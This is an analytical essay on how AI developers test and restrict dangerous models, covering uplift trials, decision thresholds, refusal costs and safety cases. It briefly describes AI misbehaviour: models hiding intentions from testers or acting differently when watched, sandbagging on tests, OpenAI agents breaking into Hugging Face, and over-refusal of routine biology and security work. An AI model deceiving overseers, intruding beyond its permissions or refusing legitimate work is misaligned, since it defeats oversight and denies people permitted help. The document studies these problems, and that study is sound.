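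OpenAI treated the agent as having High biological capability despite this result. That was consistent, because the High threshold concerns what the model could do for a novice without safeguards. The trial's participants used an early version of the finished product, which had been trained to refuse dangerous requests and had other protections. Those safeguards may be why the quizzes found little uplift. OpenAI reported the trial as a test of its safeguards and based the designation on its argument from small steps.

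Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI cites the trial as showing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". This claim is too strong, because the abrin result is compatible with a gain of up to 15 percentage points, by a rough calculation from the published intervals.

### How strict should the standard be?

Two standards proposed in 2026 for such trials differ on how much evidence a claim of uplift needs. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, at the usual 5% significance threshold. If a trial finds no significant effect, they want an equivalence test before anyone claims the model is safe. They also warn that strict corrections for testing many outcomes can hide real risks, and ask researchers to publish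 both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a much stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, a p-value below 0.005, on the grounds that early mistakes in a young field set bad precedents. It covers trials of all kinds, including those on productivity and education, where exaggerated claims about AI are a bigger worry than missed dangers. Its 33 guidelines also include deciding in advance what size of effect would matter in practice, and stating in the abstract whether the trial tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. It suggests equivalence tests for small effects but doesn't require them.

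Tightening the limit from 5% to 0.5% would make it harder to rule a capability in. The laboratory trial was planned with about 75 people per group, to give it a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect at the 5% limit. At 0.5%, the same trial would have had about a 64% chance, and getting back to 90% would have taken roughly 130 people per group. If a developer treats models as harmless until someone proves otherwise, the stricter limit alone would lead it to clear more models that are in fact dangerous.

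For a claim that uplift is below the margin, the stricter limit has the opposite effect, because the developer then needs stronger evidence of safety. So it makes little sense to argue about 0.05 or 0.005 before settling the starting hypothesis. If researchers agree with Vaccaro and colleagues that missing a danger is the worse mistake, then for release decisions they should apply the stricter limit to claims of safety and a looser one to warnings.

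The size of effect a trial is designed to detect matters at least as much. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect of concern. A trial with a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift would have only about a 70% chance of detecting a threefold one, assuming similar precision. Anyone who considers a threefold uplift dangerous would need a larger trial.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this approach. After trying out a protocol on volunteers, its authors concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies. They argue that nobody currently uses such studies to make a yes-or-no decision, so researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour. Their advice to look beyond a single result is sound, as the step-by-step records of Hong and colleagues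 show. But Anthropic did use a trial to help decide which safeguards two models needed, and that was a yes-or-no decision. For such decisions, a developer needs to know the largest uplift that is consistent with the data.

### Results that arrive too late

Good trials are also slow and expensive. The participants studied by Hong and colleagues attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. The models available to the AI group also changed during the trial. GPT-5 was added about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. By the time the paper was published, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. A developer that had to wait for such a trial before every release could hardly release anything. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled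 Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges this difficulty but does not solve it.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predict uplift for each new model, and run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction exceeds a set threshold. This would save a lot of time, but there is little data to base the forecasts on, since their table contains only a handful of uplift ratios, from studies with different tasks. Hong and colleagues found that models which outscore experts on biology benchmarks gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, so a forecast would also have to account for that gap.

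If a trial finds dangerous uplift, the finding will usually hold for later models too, because they tend to be at least as capable. But a finding that uplift is small may not hold for the next model released. To keep relying on it, a developer would have to show that the new model is no more helpful than the one in the trial.

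## Which mistake costs more, missing a danger or restricting a harmless model?

If missing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, a developer should restrict any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Current tests often can't justify an estimate that low for a capable model, so the decision may depend more on the relative harms of the two mistakes than on the test results. Those harms are hard to estimate, and restrictions can do serious harm too.

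### A rule for choosing between two mistakes

Let a be the cost of a false positive (restricting a harmless model) and b the cost of a false negative (missing a dangerous one). If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and not restricting it has an expected cost of pb. The developer should restrict the model if pb is greater than (1 − p)a, which is the same as

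p > a/(a + b).

| How many times b exceeds a | Restrict if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 1 (equal costs) | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the rule matches the civil courts' standard of "more likely true than not". If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as restricting a harmless model, anyone who wants to clear the model has to be about 99% sure that it is harmless.

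The loss b is an average over everything that might follow from releasing a dangerous model, so it is usually far below the loss in the worst case. Suppose the loss from the worst attack would be a million times a, the loss from a needless restriction, but only one dangerous model in 10,000 would ever lead to such an attack. That risk adds 100a to b.

Now suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and runs a test. A dangerous model would pass as harmless 10% of the time, and a harmless one 70% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous becomes

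(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.01/0.64 ≈ 1.6%.

This probability is still above 0.99%, so with a cost ratio of 100 the developer should restrict the model even after a reassuring result. If the test flags the model as dangerous, the probability rises to 25% and the developer should also restrict it, so the test isn't worth running for this decision. It could change the decision only if b were between 3 and 63 times a. At a ratio of 100, the developer could justify leaving the model unrestricted only with a test that wrongly passes fewer than 6.3% of dangerous models, or with a reassuring result from a second independent test as good as the first, which would lower the probability to about 0.2%.

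The rule also determines where the burden of proof should start. In this example, the initial probability of 10% is above the threshold, so the model starts out restricted and whoever wants to lift the restriction needs evidence. If the initial probability were 0.5% and nothing else changed, the burden would be on whoever wanted to impose a restriction.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers have long discussed the idea that the evidence required for a claim should depend on how bad a mistake would be. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He noted that people would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake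 about the drug could kill someone. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of their scientific work. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to the people who would act on it. Suppose tests show that a batch of polio vaccine very probably contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. If a scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the answer may be wrong for one of them.

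Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey said that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Heather Douglas raised a more practical problem in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She used Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and argued that scientists take such risks long before they report a result. Her example was a 1978 study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the third, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Regulators are more likely to be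 too lenient if a pathologist treats every borderline growth as harmless, and too strict if the pathologist treats them all as cancer. Hiding from pathologists which rats had received dioxin could not fully solve this, because at the higher doses the livers showed other signs of poisoning. Douglas later urged scientists to consider the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly" (quoted in *Inductive Risk*).

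For AI models, Jeffrey is right that a probability is more useful than a verdict. The same tests may inform decisions about whether to offer a model through a monitored service and whether to publish its weights, and a missed danger would usually do more harm if the weights were published. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, which lumped together all chances below 50%, was of little use to anyone with a threshold near 1%. But testers also make choices like those of Douglas's pathologists, for example when they decide how many points to deduct for an error in a plan to acquire a weapon. They should publish those choices along with the probability.

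### When a looser standard saves more lives

It can also be reasonable to accept weaker evidence of benefit when rejecting a useful treatment would do more harm than approving a useless one. A new drug usually has to pass a trial designed so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which error rate would minimise the expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, the optimal rate was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the standard one. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so by their calculation the standard rate is too lenient.

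In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explained the method, rating the severity of each disease from 0 to 1 using U.S. data on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the adverse effects of medical treatment scored 0.07. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a drug that works therefore does about 10 times as much harm per patient as approving one that doesn't. Leaving aside harm during the trial, a regulator following the rule above would approve a pancreatic cancer drug once it had about a 9% chance of working, and a prostate cancer drug once it had about a 58% chance. The earlier version also found optimal error rates of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

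These percentages depend on strong assumptions: a 50% initial chance that the drug works, only one possible size of benefit, and the same figure for side effects whatever the drug. If fewer candidate drugs work, the optimal error rates would be lower. A regulator that worries only about approving bad drugs will let some patients die for lack of good ones, and that conclusion is more secure than the percentages. Restricting a model that speeds up medical research could have the same effect. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to benefit the world is in biology and medicine, the fields in which it has imposed some of its strictest safeguards.

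### How bad a missed danger could be

The evidence that b is large is mostly indirect. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. It also cites a U.S. intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence of ability and motive, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely an attack is or how many people would die.

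Another argument for a high b is that some harm is irreversible. A developer that restricts a harmless model can lift the restriction when better evidence arrives, so the loss depends partly on how long that takes. But nobody can recall a contagious virus after it has spread. A developer that discovers a danger after release can limit the damage by adding safeguards if people use the model through its own service, but not if they have already downloaded the weights.

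### What restrictions cost

Averaged over all users, the burden of strict safeguards can be small. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, reports that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later design used computing more efficiently than the three others it was compared with. In that design, a simple classifier checks every exchange first, and a stronger set of classifiers forms a second stage.

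The overall refusal rate can stay low even when a few people are refused often. If serious biology made up 1% of conversations, a classifier that blocked 38% of those conversations would raise the overall rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Several groups measured refusals in biology in 2026 and got very different results.

| Benchmark | What the researchers tested | Refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
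| BioTIER | 144 harmless biology questions, some close to dangerous topics | At most 25%; near zero for most models |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 61 routine research tasks based on published work | 7% to 74% |
| RefusalBench | 141 protein-design requests, from harmless to dual-use | 0.1% to 94.6% |

The lowest rates come from SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which covers 52 models, some of them several years old. The harmless questions that cautious models refused were usually close to dangerous topics. SecureBio also found that stricter safeguards need not harm ordinary users. After Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards, the model's refusals of dangerous and dual-use questions rose by almost 30%, but it answered harmless questions as often as before.

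LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports much worse results for working scientists. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them. Its tests included 46 tasks that looked like normal research but concealed a hazard. The models refused only 1% to 62% of these, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. LatchBio attributed this to filters that react to words such as "pathogen". With GPT-5.5, a filter on OpenAI's service blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Such filters increase *a* and may do little to prevent the harm counted in *b*.

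The upper figure for RefusalBench, 94.6%, is harder to interpret because it may include reasonable refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to design similar proteins for targets that ranged from a human protein to a bacterial toxin. A protein that binds to a toxin could help to neutralise it, but a developer might still reasonably refuse the request. The paper also measures how well a model tells requests apart, which is more useful. This score is the model's refusal rate on clearly dangerous requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than those of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests. The preprint comes from a single company and used only 15 clearly dangerous requests, so small differences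 between models mean little.

In security work, defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses 2,390 prompts from a U.S. student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused legitimate requests that contained security terms, most often when the task was securing systems, analysing malware or looking for weaknesses, which are some of a defender's most important tasks.

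Even a low refusal rate can disrupt automated work, because one refusal may stop the whole job. If a classifier has a 2% chance of wrongly blocking each step, independently of the others, a 20-step research task has a 33% chance of being interrupted. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might pause or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

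Some people lose access entirely. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, Opus 5. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users but thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it updated the classifier that diverts these questions, and in its tests the new version diverted about 85% fewer. The change helped patients, students and clinicians most, but Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

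Frequent precautionary warnings might also lose credibility, and people could then ignore one that matters. If 100 models each have a 1.6% chance of being dangerous, only one or two are expected to be dangerous, so a developer that restricts them all will mostly raise false alarms. This loss of credibility is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. LatchBio claims that refusals reduce biologists' trust in AI tools, which is a different effect. Developers can limit the problem by distinguishing a precaution from a finding of danger, as OpenAI did with Astra.

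### Precaution can create risks of its own

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle defeats itself. If people must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, they may be unable to regulate or to refrain from regulating, since either could cause it. For example, OpenAI acknowledged that limiting the hacking abilities of its Astra model would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, and attackers might exploit the weaknesses that remain.

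Sunstein's argument works against a rule of taking precautions whenever serious harm is possible, but it doesn't refute the decision rule, because *a* should include the harm caused by a restriction. Suppose that restricting a harmless model would leave defenders so exposed that *a* rises from a hundredth of *b* to a tenth. The threshold then rises from about 1% to 9%, and the developer in the earlier example should release the model after the reassuring test. A developer that counts only inconvenience and lost sales will set the threshold too low. The increase in *a* may be larger for hacking than for biological weapons, because defenders can often fix a software flaw quickly once they find it, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

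### If other developers are less careful

A cautious developer may also lose users to rivals with weaker safeguards. It would then lose income and influence to less careful companies, which would increase a. Separately, if attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, restricting a model would prevent little harm, which would reduce b.

SecureBio's results give some support to the first claim. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, refused fewer than half of the dangerous and dual-use questions. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in ability, and warns that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are available. If 90% of would-be attackers could switch to an equally useful model, b would fall by 90% and a ratio of 100 would become 10.

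But this reduction applies only once the other model is as capable. Until then, restricting the leading model still denies attackers the best help available, and four months could be enough to improve defences. A low refusal rate doesn't show that a rival's model is that capable, and tests of that model's abilities have the same weaknesses as a developer's tests of its own model.

The second claim has less evidence. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal can end an automated project, which gives researchers a reason to choose a permissive model, but they didn't measure how many switch. The argument is also self-defeating if every developer uses it, since each would drop its safeguards because it expected the others to do so. That is a reason to seek common rules, which would let developers restrict dangerous models without losing users to one another.

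### When nobody knows the cost

The hardest objection to the decision rule is that nobody can estimate b with confidence. Jeffrey thought numerical values for outcomes were even harder to justify than probabilities. But he pointed out that a choice between two actions requires only ratios, so a developer doesn't have to assign a value to a pandemic. It can calculate the ratio at which its decision would change and judge whether the true ratio is likely to be higher or lower. After the reassuring test in the example, that ratio was 63. Someone who puts the ratio at 200 would restrict the model, as would someone who puts it at 10,000, but someone who puts it at 20 would not, and the calculation can't resolve that disagreement.

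The probability can be just as uncertain. If the developer had started from a 6% chance of danger instead of 10%, the reassuring result would have lowered it to 0.9%, just below the threshold for a ratio of 100. In close cases like this, the rule mainly helps people see which assumption they disagree about.

A very large b causes a different problem. If b is a million times a, the developer has to restrict any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, and no current test could clear a capable model. Jeffrey compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous reward outweighs a tiny probability. He also thought minimax, the rule of making the worst expected loss as small as possible, was too cautious as a general rule. With the losses and the test in the example, it would restrict every model, however unlikely the model was to be dangerous. But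 he accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, and regretted that nobody had explained when. Developers can at least count unlikely outcomes on both sides. If they include a small chance of an engineered pandemic in b, they should include in a a small chance that the restricted model would have helped to stop a natural one.

### Safeguards between all and nothing

The developer can also choose a partial safeguard. Suppose blocking all biology questions causes a loss of a if the model is harmless and prevents all the extra harm if it is dangerous, while a narrow classifier causes a twentieth of that loss and prevents 80% of the harm. If b is 100 times a, the expected losses, in units of a, are as follows.

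| Probability of danger | No extra safeguards | Narrow classifier | Full block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | **0.05** | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1.6% (after a reassuring test) | 1.56 | **0.36** | 0.98 |
| 25% (after an alarming test) | 25.00 | 5.04 | **0.75** |

The narrow classifier has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 0.06% and 4.5%. If a full block had been the only restriction available, the developer would have imposed it whatever the test showed. Adding the classifier makes the test useful again, because the developer should now choose the classifier after a reassuring result and the block after an alarming one.

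Anthropic aimed its precautionary safeguards on Claude Opus 4 narrowly, at long sequences of help with weapons. It did not try to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It used a much broader block for Fable 5, which it had assessed as able to give significant uplift. When a request was blocked, a weaker model answered it instead of the user getting a refusal, so users lost only the difference between the two models.

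Developers can also vary the safeguards by user or by request. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets professionals use some models under more permissive rules for biology. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each security request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how much harm could result, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. For example, an attacker could ask a model to scan a private program for common flaws, but the program's owners probably ask more often and benefit from the answer.

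These conclusions depend on classifiers that can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. The invented narrow classifier above is assumed to prevent 80% of the harm, but the strictest combination in LatchBio's tests refused only 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard, and it severely hindered routine research. If the narrow classifier prevented only 30% of the harm, its expected cost after the reassuring test would be 1.14a, and the full block would again be better.

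## Should developers have to show that their models are safe?

Akash Wasil's *Reframing the burden of proof* (2023) argued that a company should have to show that its model is safe. Some people in AI testing at the time thought a company should be free to release a model if outside evaluators had found nothing wrong with it, which Wasil called dangerous thinking. By the end of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed versions of a duty to show safety for models above a capability threshold, but OpenAI's proposal left open how anyone would enforce it.

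### Wasil's case against assuming safety

Wasil thought the possible losses far outweighed the possible gains. If a company released a model that turned out to be catastrophic, humanity might never recover, whereas holding back a safe one would delay its benefits by a few years or decades. He also doubted that tests would find every danger, partly because a model might hide its intentions from its testers. He expected outside evaluators to have less money, expertise and access to the newest models than the companies they were checking. He wanted a government or government-approved body to review each company's evidence.

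The argument about losses applies the decision rule from the previous section and assumes that missing a danger would do very great harm, so anyone who thinks the harm would be much smaller can reject it. The doubt about tests is a better objection to the practice Wasil was criticising. If evaluators would miss many dangers, finding none is weak evidence that a model is safe. But this doubt is also a problem for his own proposal, because a company using the same tests will find it just as hard to show that the dangers are absent.

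### What "affirmative safety" would require

A year later, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a proposal for regulators. The regulator would list categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and developers would have to show that they keep the risks below those levels. The paper's example limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, hacking and widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock.

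These limits are only illustrations, and the table that lists them doesn't specify whether they apply per year, per model or to the whole industry. A regulator would have to decide which. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 per model, a hundred models that each just met it would together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

The approach comes from fields such as nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable data, so *Affirmative safety* suggests several other kinds of evidence.

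Behavioural evidence concerns what a model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice helps train a model by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether it has learned the task or only how to give answers that look right to a novice. Cognitive evidence concerns what happens inside the model. Suppose two models give identical answers, but one follows instructions only when it infers that someone is paying attention. A developer would have to tell them apart by their internal workings alone, or pick out an unknown number of deceptive models from a group of 100. Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the model, and could include mathematical proof that it will stay within certain bounds. The paper also recommends operational evidence about information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

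Developers could not have supplied most of the technical evidence when the paper appeared. The paper acknowledges that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that leading models had few formal guarantees. That left behavioural tests, which Wasil had doubted.

### Why the developer and not the evaluators?

The developer knows much more about a model than anyone else. It has the training data, the intermediate versions and the records of how its own staff use the model, and it decides how much of this outsiders see. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's findings.

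The developer also controls the resources for testing, including how long outsiders can test a model. As with trials on people, the developer has no reason to allow thorough testing unless an inconclusive result counts against the model.

Fairness is another reason to make developers produce evidence of safety, since they earn the income from a release while other people bear much of the harm if the model is dangerous. Makers of infant cribs often have to supply evidence that their products are safe, and AI companies can afford to do the same. But fairness doesn't justify letting developers judge the evidence, because a company that pays for its own testing will want its model to pass.

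Finally, a developer that benefits from not knowing whether its model is dangerous has a reason not to test it. Suppose that releasing a model without extra safeguards is worth $500 million more to its developer than releasing it with them, and that a thorough test costs $5 million and has a 70% chance of clearing the model. If models are presumed harmless until someone shows otherwise, the developer can collect the $500 million without testing, and testing would cost it $155 million on average ($5 million for the test plus a 30% chance of losing $500 million). If models are presumed dangerous until the developer shows otherwise, it would gain $345 million on average by testing, after paying for the test.

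Requiring developers to show that their models are safe gives them a reason to test, but also a reason to choose tests that the models will pass. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about mandatory risk reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He doesn't know how to specify a report that a determined company couldn't game, and thinks such reports are useful only to the extent that companies respect the spirit of the exercise. Developers' evidence therefore needs a reviewer who can reject it if it is weak.

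### Safety cases and the argument from inability

In nuclear power, aviation and some other dangerous industries, companies often present their evidence as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the setting in which the argument holds. The objectives state what counts as safe enough, such as a maximum level of risk. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator. All of them assume the system is unsafe unless the arguments are convincing.

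Safety cases became common after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of a whole system. An AI developer that follows its own safety policy exactly is in a similar position to a company that followed those rules. To make a safety case, it would also have to explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable, including why the capability thresholds are set at the right level.

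There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but practitioners are partly judging their own work. Critics warn that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review.

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch one as an illustration, without claiming it would be sufficient. In their sketch, the developer sets "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and shows that the model has not crossed them. The full argument needs five premises.

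| Premise | Evidence the developer could offer | How the premise could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified every serious way the model could cause a catastrophe | A report on how it searched for risks, with outside checks | An attacker finds a route that nobody listed |
| A model below the red lines could not cause serious harm | Advice from experts on where to draw the lines | A line is too high, or several weaker abilities combine |
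| The tests would show if the model had crossed a red line | Test methods; a report from outside testers | Poor elicitation, sandbagging or unrealistic tasks |
| The model's results are below the red lines | Test results | The model scores too high |
| The model will stay below the red lines while people use it | Forecasts of how much better tools and prompts could improve it | Improvements exceed the forecast |

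For the last premise, the sketch includes a buffer that covers a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, as well as some further training. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

Although nobody has published a count of how often each premise fails, in the cases since 2025 it has usually been the premise about the model's results, as with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5.3-Codex. Those failures are easy to see, but the premise that the tests would reveal a dangerous ability may fail just as often without anyone noticing. For example, GPT-4 Turbo appeared nearly unable to exploit buffer overflows until someone gave it better scaffolding.

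When an inability argument fails, the developer can still argue that its safeguards are good enough, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. When the companies made precautionary designations in 2025 and 2026, they switched to relying on safeguards.

### Does a demand for proof amount to a ban?

Wasil's essay drew the objection that nobody can prove a universal negative. He had written of confidence "beyond a reasonable doubt", and one reader replied that this obviously meant banning all AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. Wasil answered that a burden on developers was quite different from a ban. But he had conceded in the essay that nobody could yet say concretely what evidence would be enough, and had urged caution until companies developed suitable tests. A rule like this would therefore ban any model that no test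 could show to be safe.

The same reader thought a looser rule would be useless. Officials might accept a 6,000-page "proof" that only large companies could afford to write, or ask for proof of something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur. Companies would then do a lot of paperwork without making their models safer.

Another reader preferred the phrase "burden of evidence", and expected that developers would in practice report how much effort they had put into attacking a model and that they had found no problems. The phrase more accurately describes what testing can achieve, but it doesn't specify who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator that always accepted such reports would again be clearing models because nobody had found anything wrong, the practice Wasil had objected to, except that the company would now do the searching.

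A standard of proof below certainty avoids the logical problem. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, discusses a duty for developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would prevent critical harm. This leaves room for doubt, but the commentary warns that developers might focus on stopping California's attorney general from proving that they had broken the rules, rather than on making their systems safe. It defends strict liability, under which developers would pay for any harm they cause.

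A number is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but the choice of number can decide the outcome. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million or more per year. Suppose that one group a year seriously attempts such an attack, and that a dangerous model would raise its chance of success by one percentage point. If a reassuring test still leaves a 1.6% chance that the model is dangerous, as in the example in the previous section, the annual risk is

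0.016 × 0.01 = 0.00016,

or about 1 in 6,000. This is 1,600 times the limit in the sketch. It is also 16 times the biological limit in *Affirmative safety*, if that limit applies per year. A developer could not meet either limit by arguing that the model is incapable, but it could meet a limit of 1 in 1,000.

Even under a strict limit, the developer could possibly release the model with safeguards. In this example, safeguards that prevented 94% of the harm would bring the risk within the limit of 1 in 100,000. Nobody can prove that safeguards will never fail either, but testers can attack them and measure how often the safeguards fail.

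Regulators should also be flexible about the kind of evidence they accept. One reply to Wasil suggested that detecting deception in a finished model may be harder than avoiding it during training. If regulators accepted only tests of finished models, companies would have little reason to improve their training methods. Wasil agreed that evidence about training could be enough.

Wasil compared his proposal to drug approval, and readers disagreed about whether aviation would be a better model. One pointed out that aviation regulators have an easier choice, because too much caution there mostly costs money, while delaying a good drug can lead to deaths. AI is probably closer to drugs in this respect, which is a reason for a less strict standard of proof than aviation's.

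### Small developers and open-weight models

The burden of proof falls more heavily on small companies because much of the cost of testing is fixed. A $5 million test costs 1% of a $500 million gain but equals the whole of a $5 million one. Regulators can reduce this burden by asking for less evidence when a model is clearly weak. For example, a small developer could compare its model with an older one that has a good safety record, which is much cheaper than running a trial with novices. This doesn't help a small company whose model is near a threshold, but such a model could do as much damage as a large company's.

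Developers of open-weight models have a harder problem, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safety training, add better tools or train the model further. The developer cannot monitor users or add safeguards later. It must therefore rely mainly on an inability argument, with a buffer large enough to cover whatever others might later do to the model. If improvements use up the buffer, a new safety case is of little use, since the developer cannot recall the model.

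Requiring developers to show that their models are safe could stop the release of open-weight models well before it stopped the release of equally capable closed ones. Researchers and small businesses that rely on open models would lose the most. Stricter treatment of open-weight models is still reasonable, because nobody can undo their release.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2026

By 2025, Anthropic had partly accepted the idea that developers should have to show their models are safe. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

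On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The burden of proof would therefore begin before release, which makes sense now that models can do damage during development, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

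Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior leaders review each safety case, including a research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The executives responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These are real checks, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to build the model.

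Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines were a good list and would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them in full. But he did not think completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also quoted a sharper criticism from Sean Heelan, who thought OpenAI was assuming that its training must go ahead and promising only to minimise incidents. Heelan thought a lab should train in this way only if it can guarantee that its models won't interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so is the lab's problem. Mowshowitz was willing to accept some damage if it was limited and OpenAI could pay for it, but not if it could be catastrophic.

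By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as an internal process. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing releases. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to complement its safety cases. Apollo will assess four points that resemble the premises of an argument: whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether strong tests can bring this out, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The last point matters most, because if models can hide such reasoning, a lack of incidents is poor evidence that they are trustworthy.

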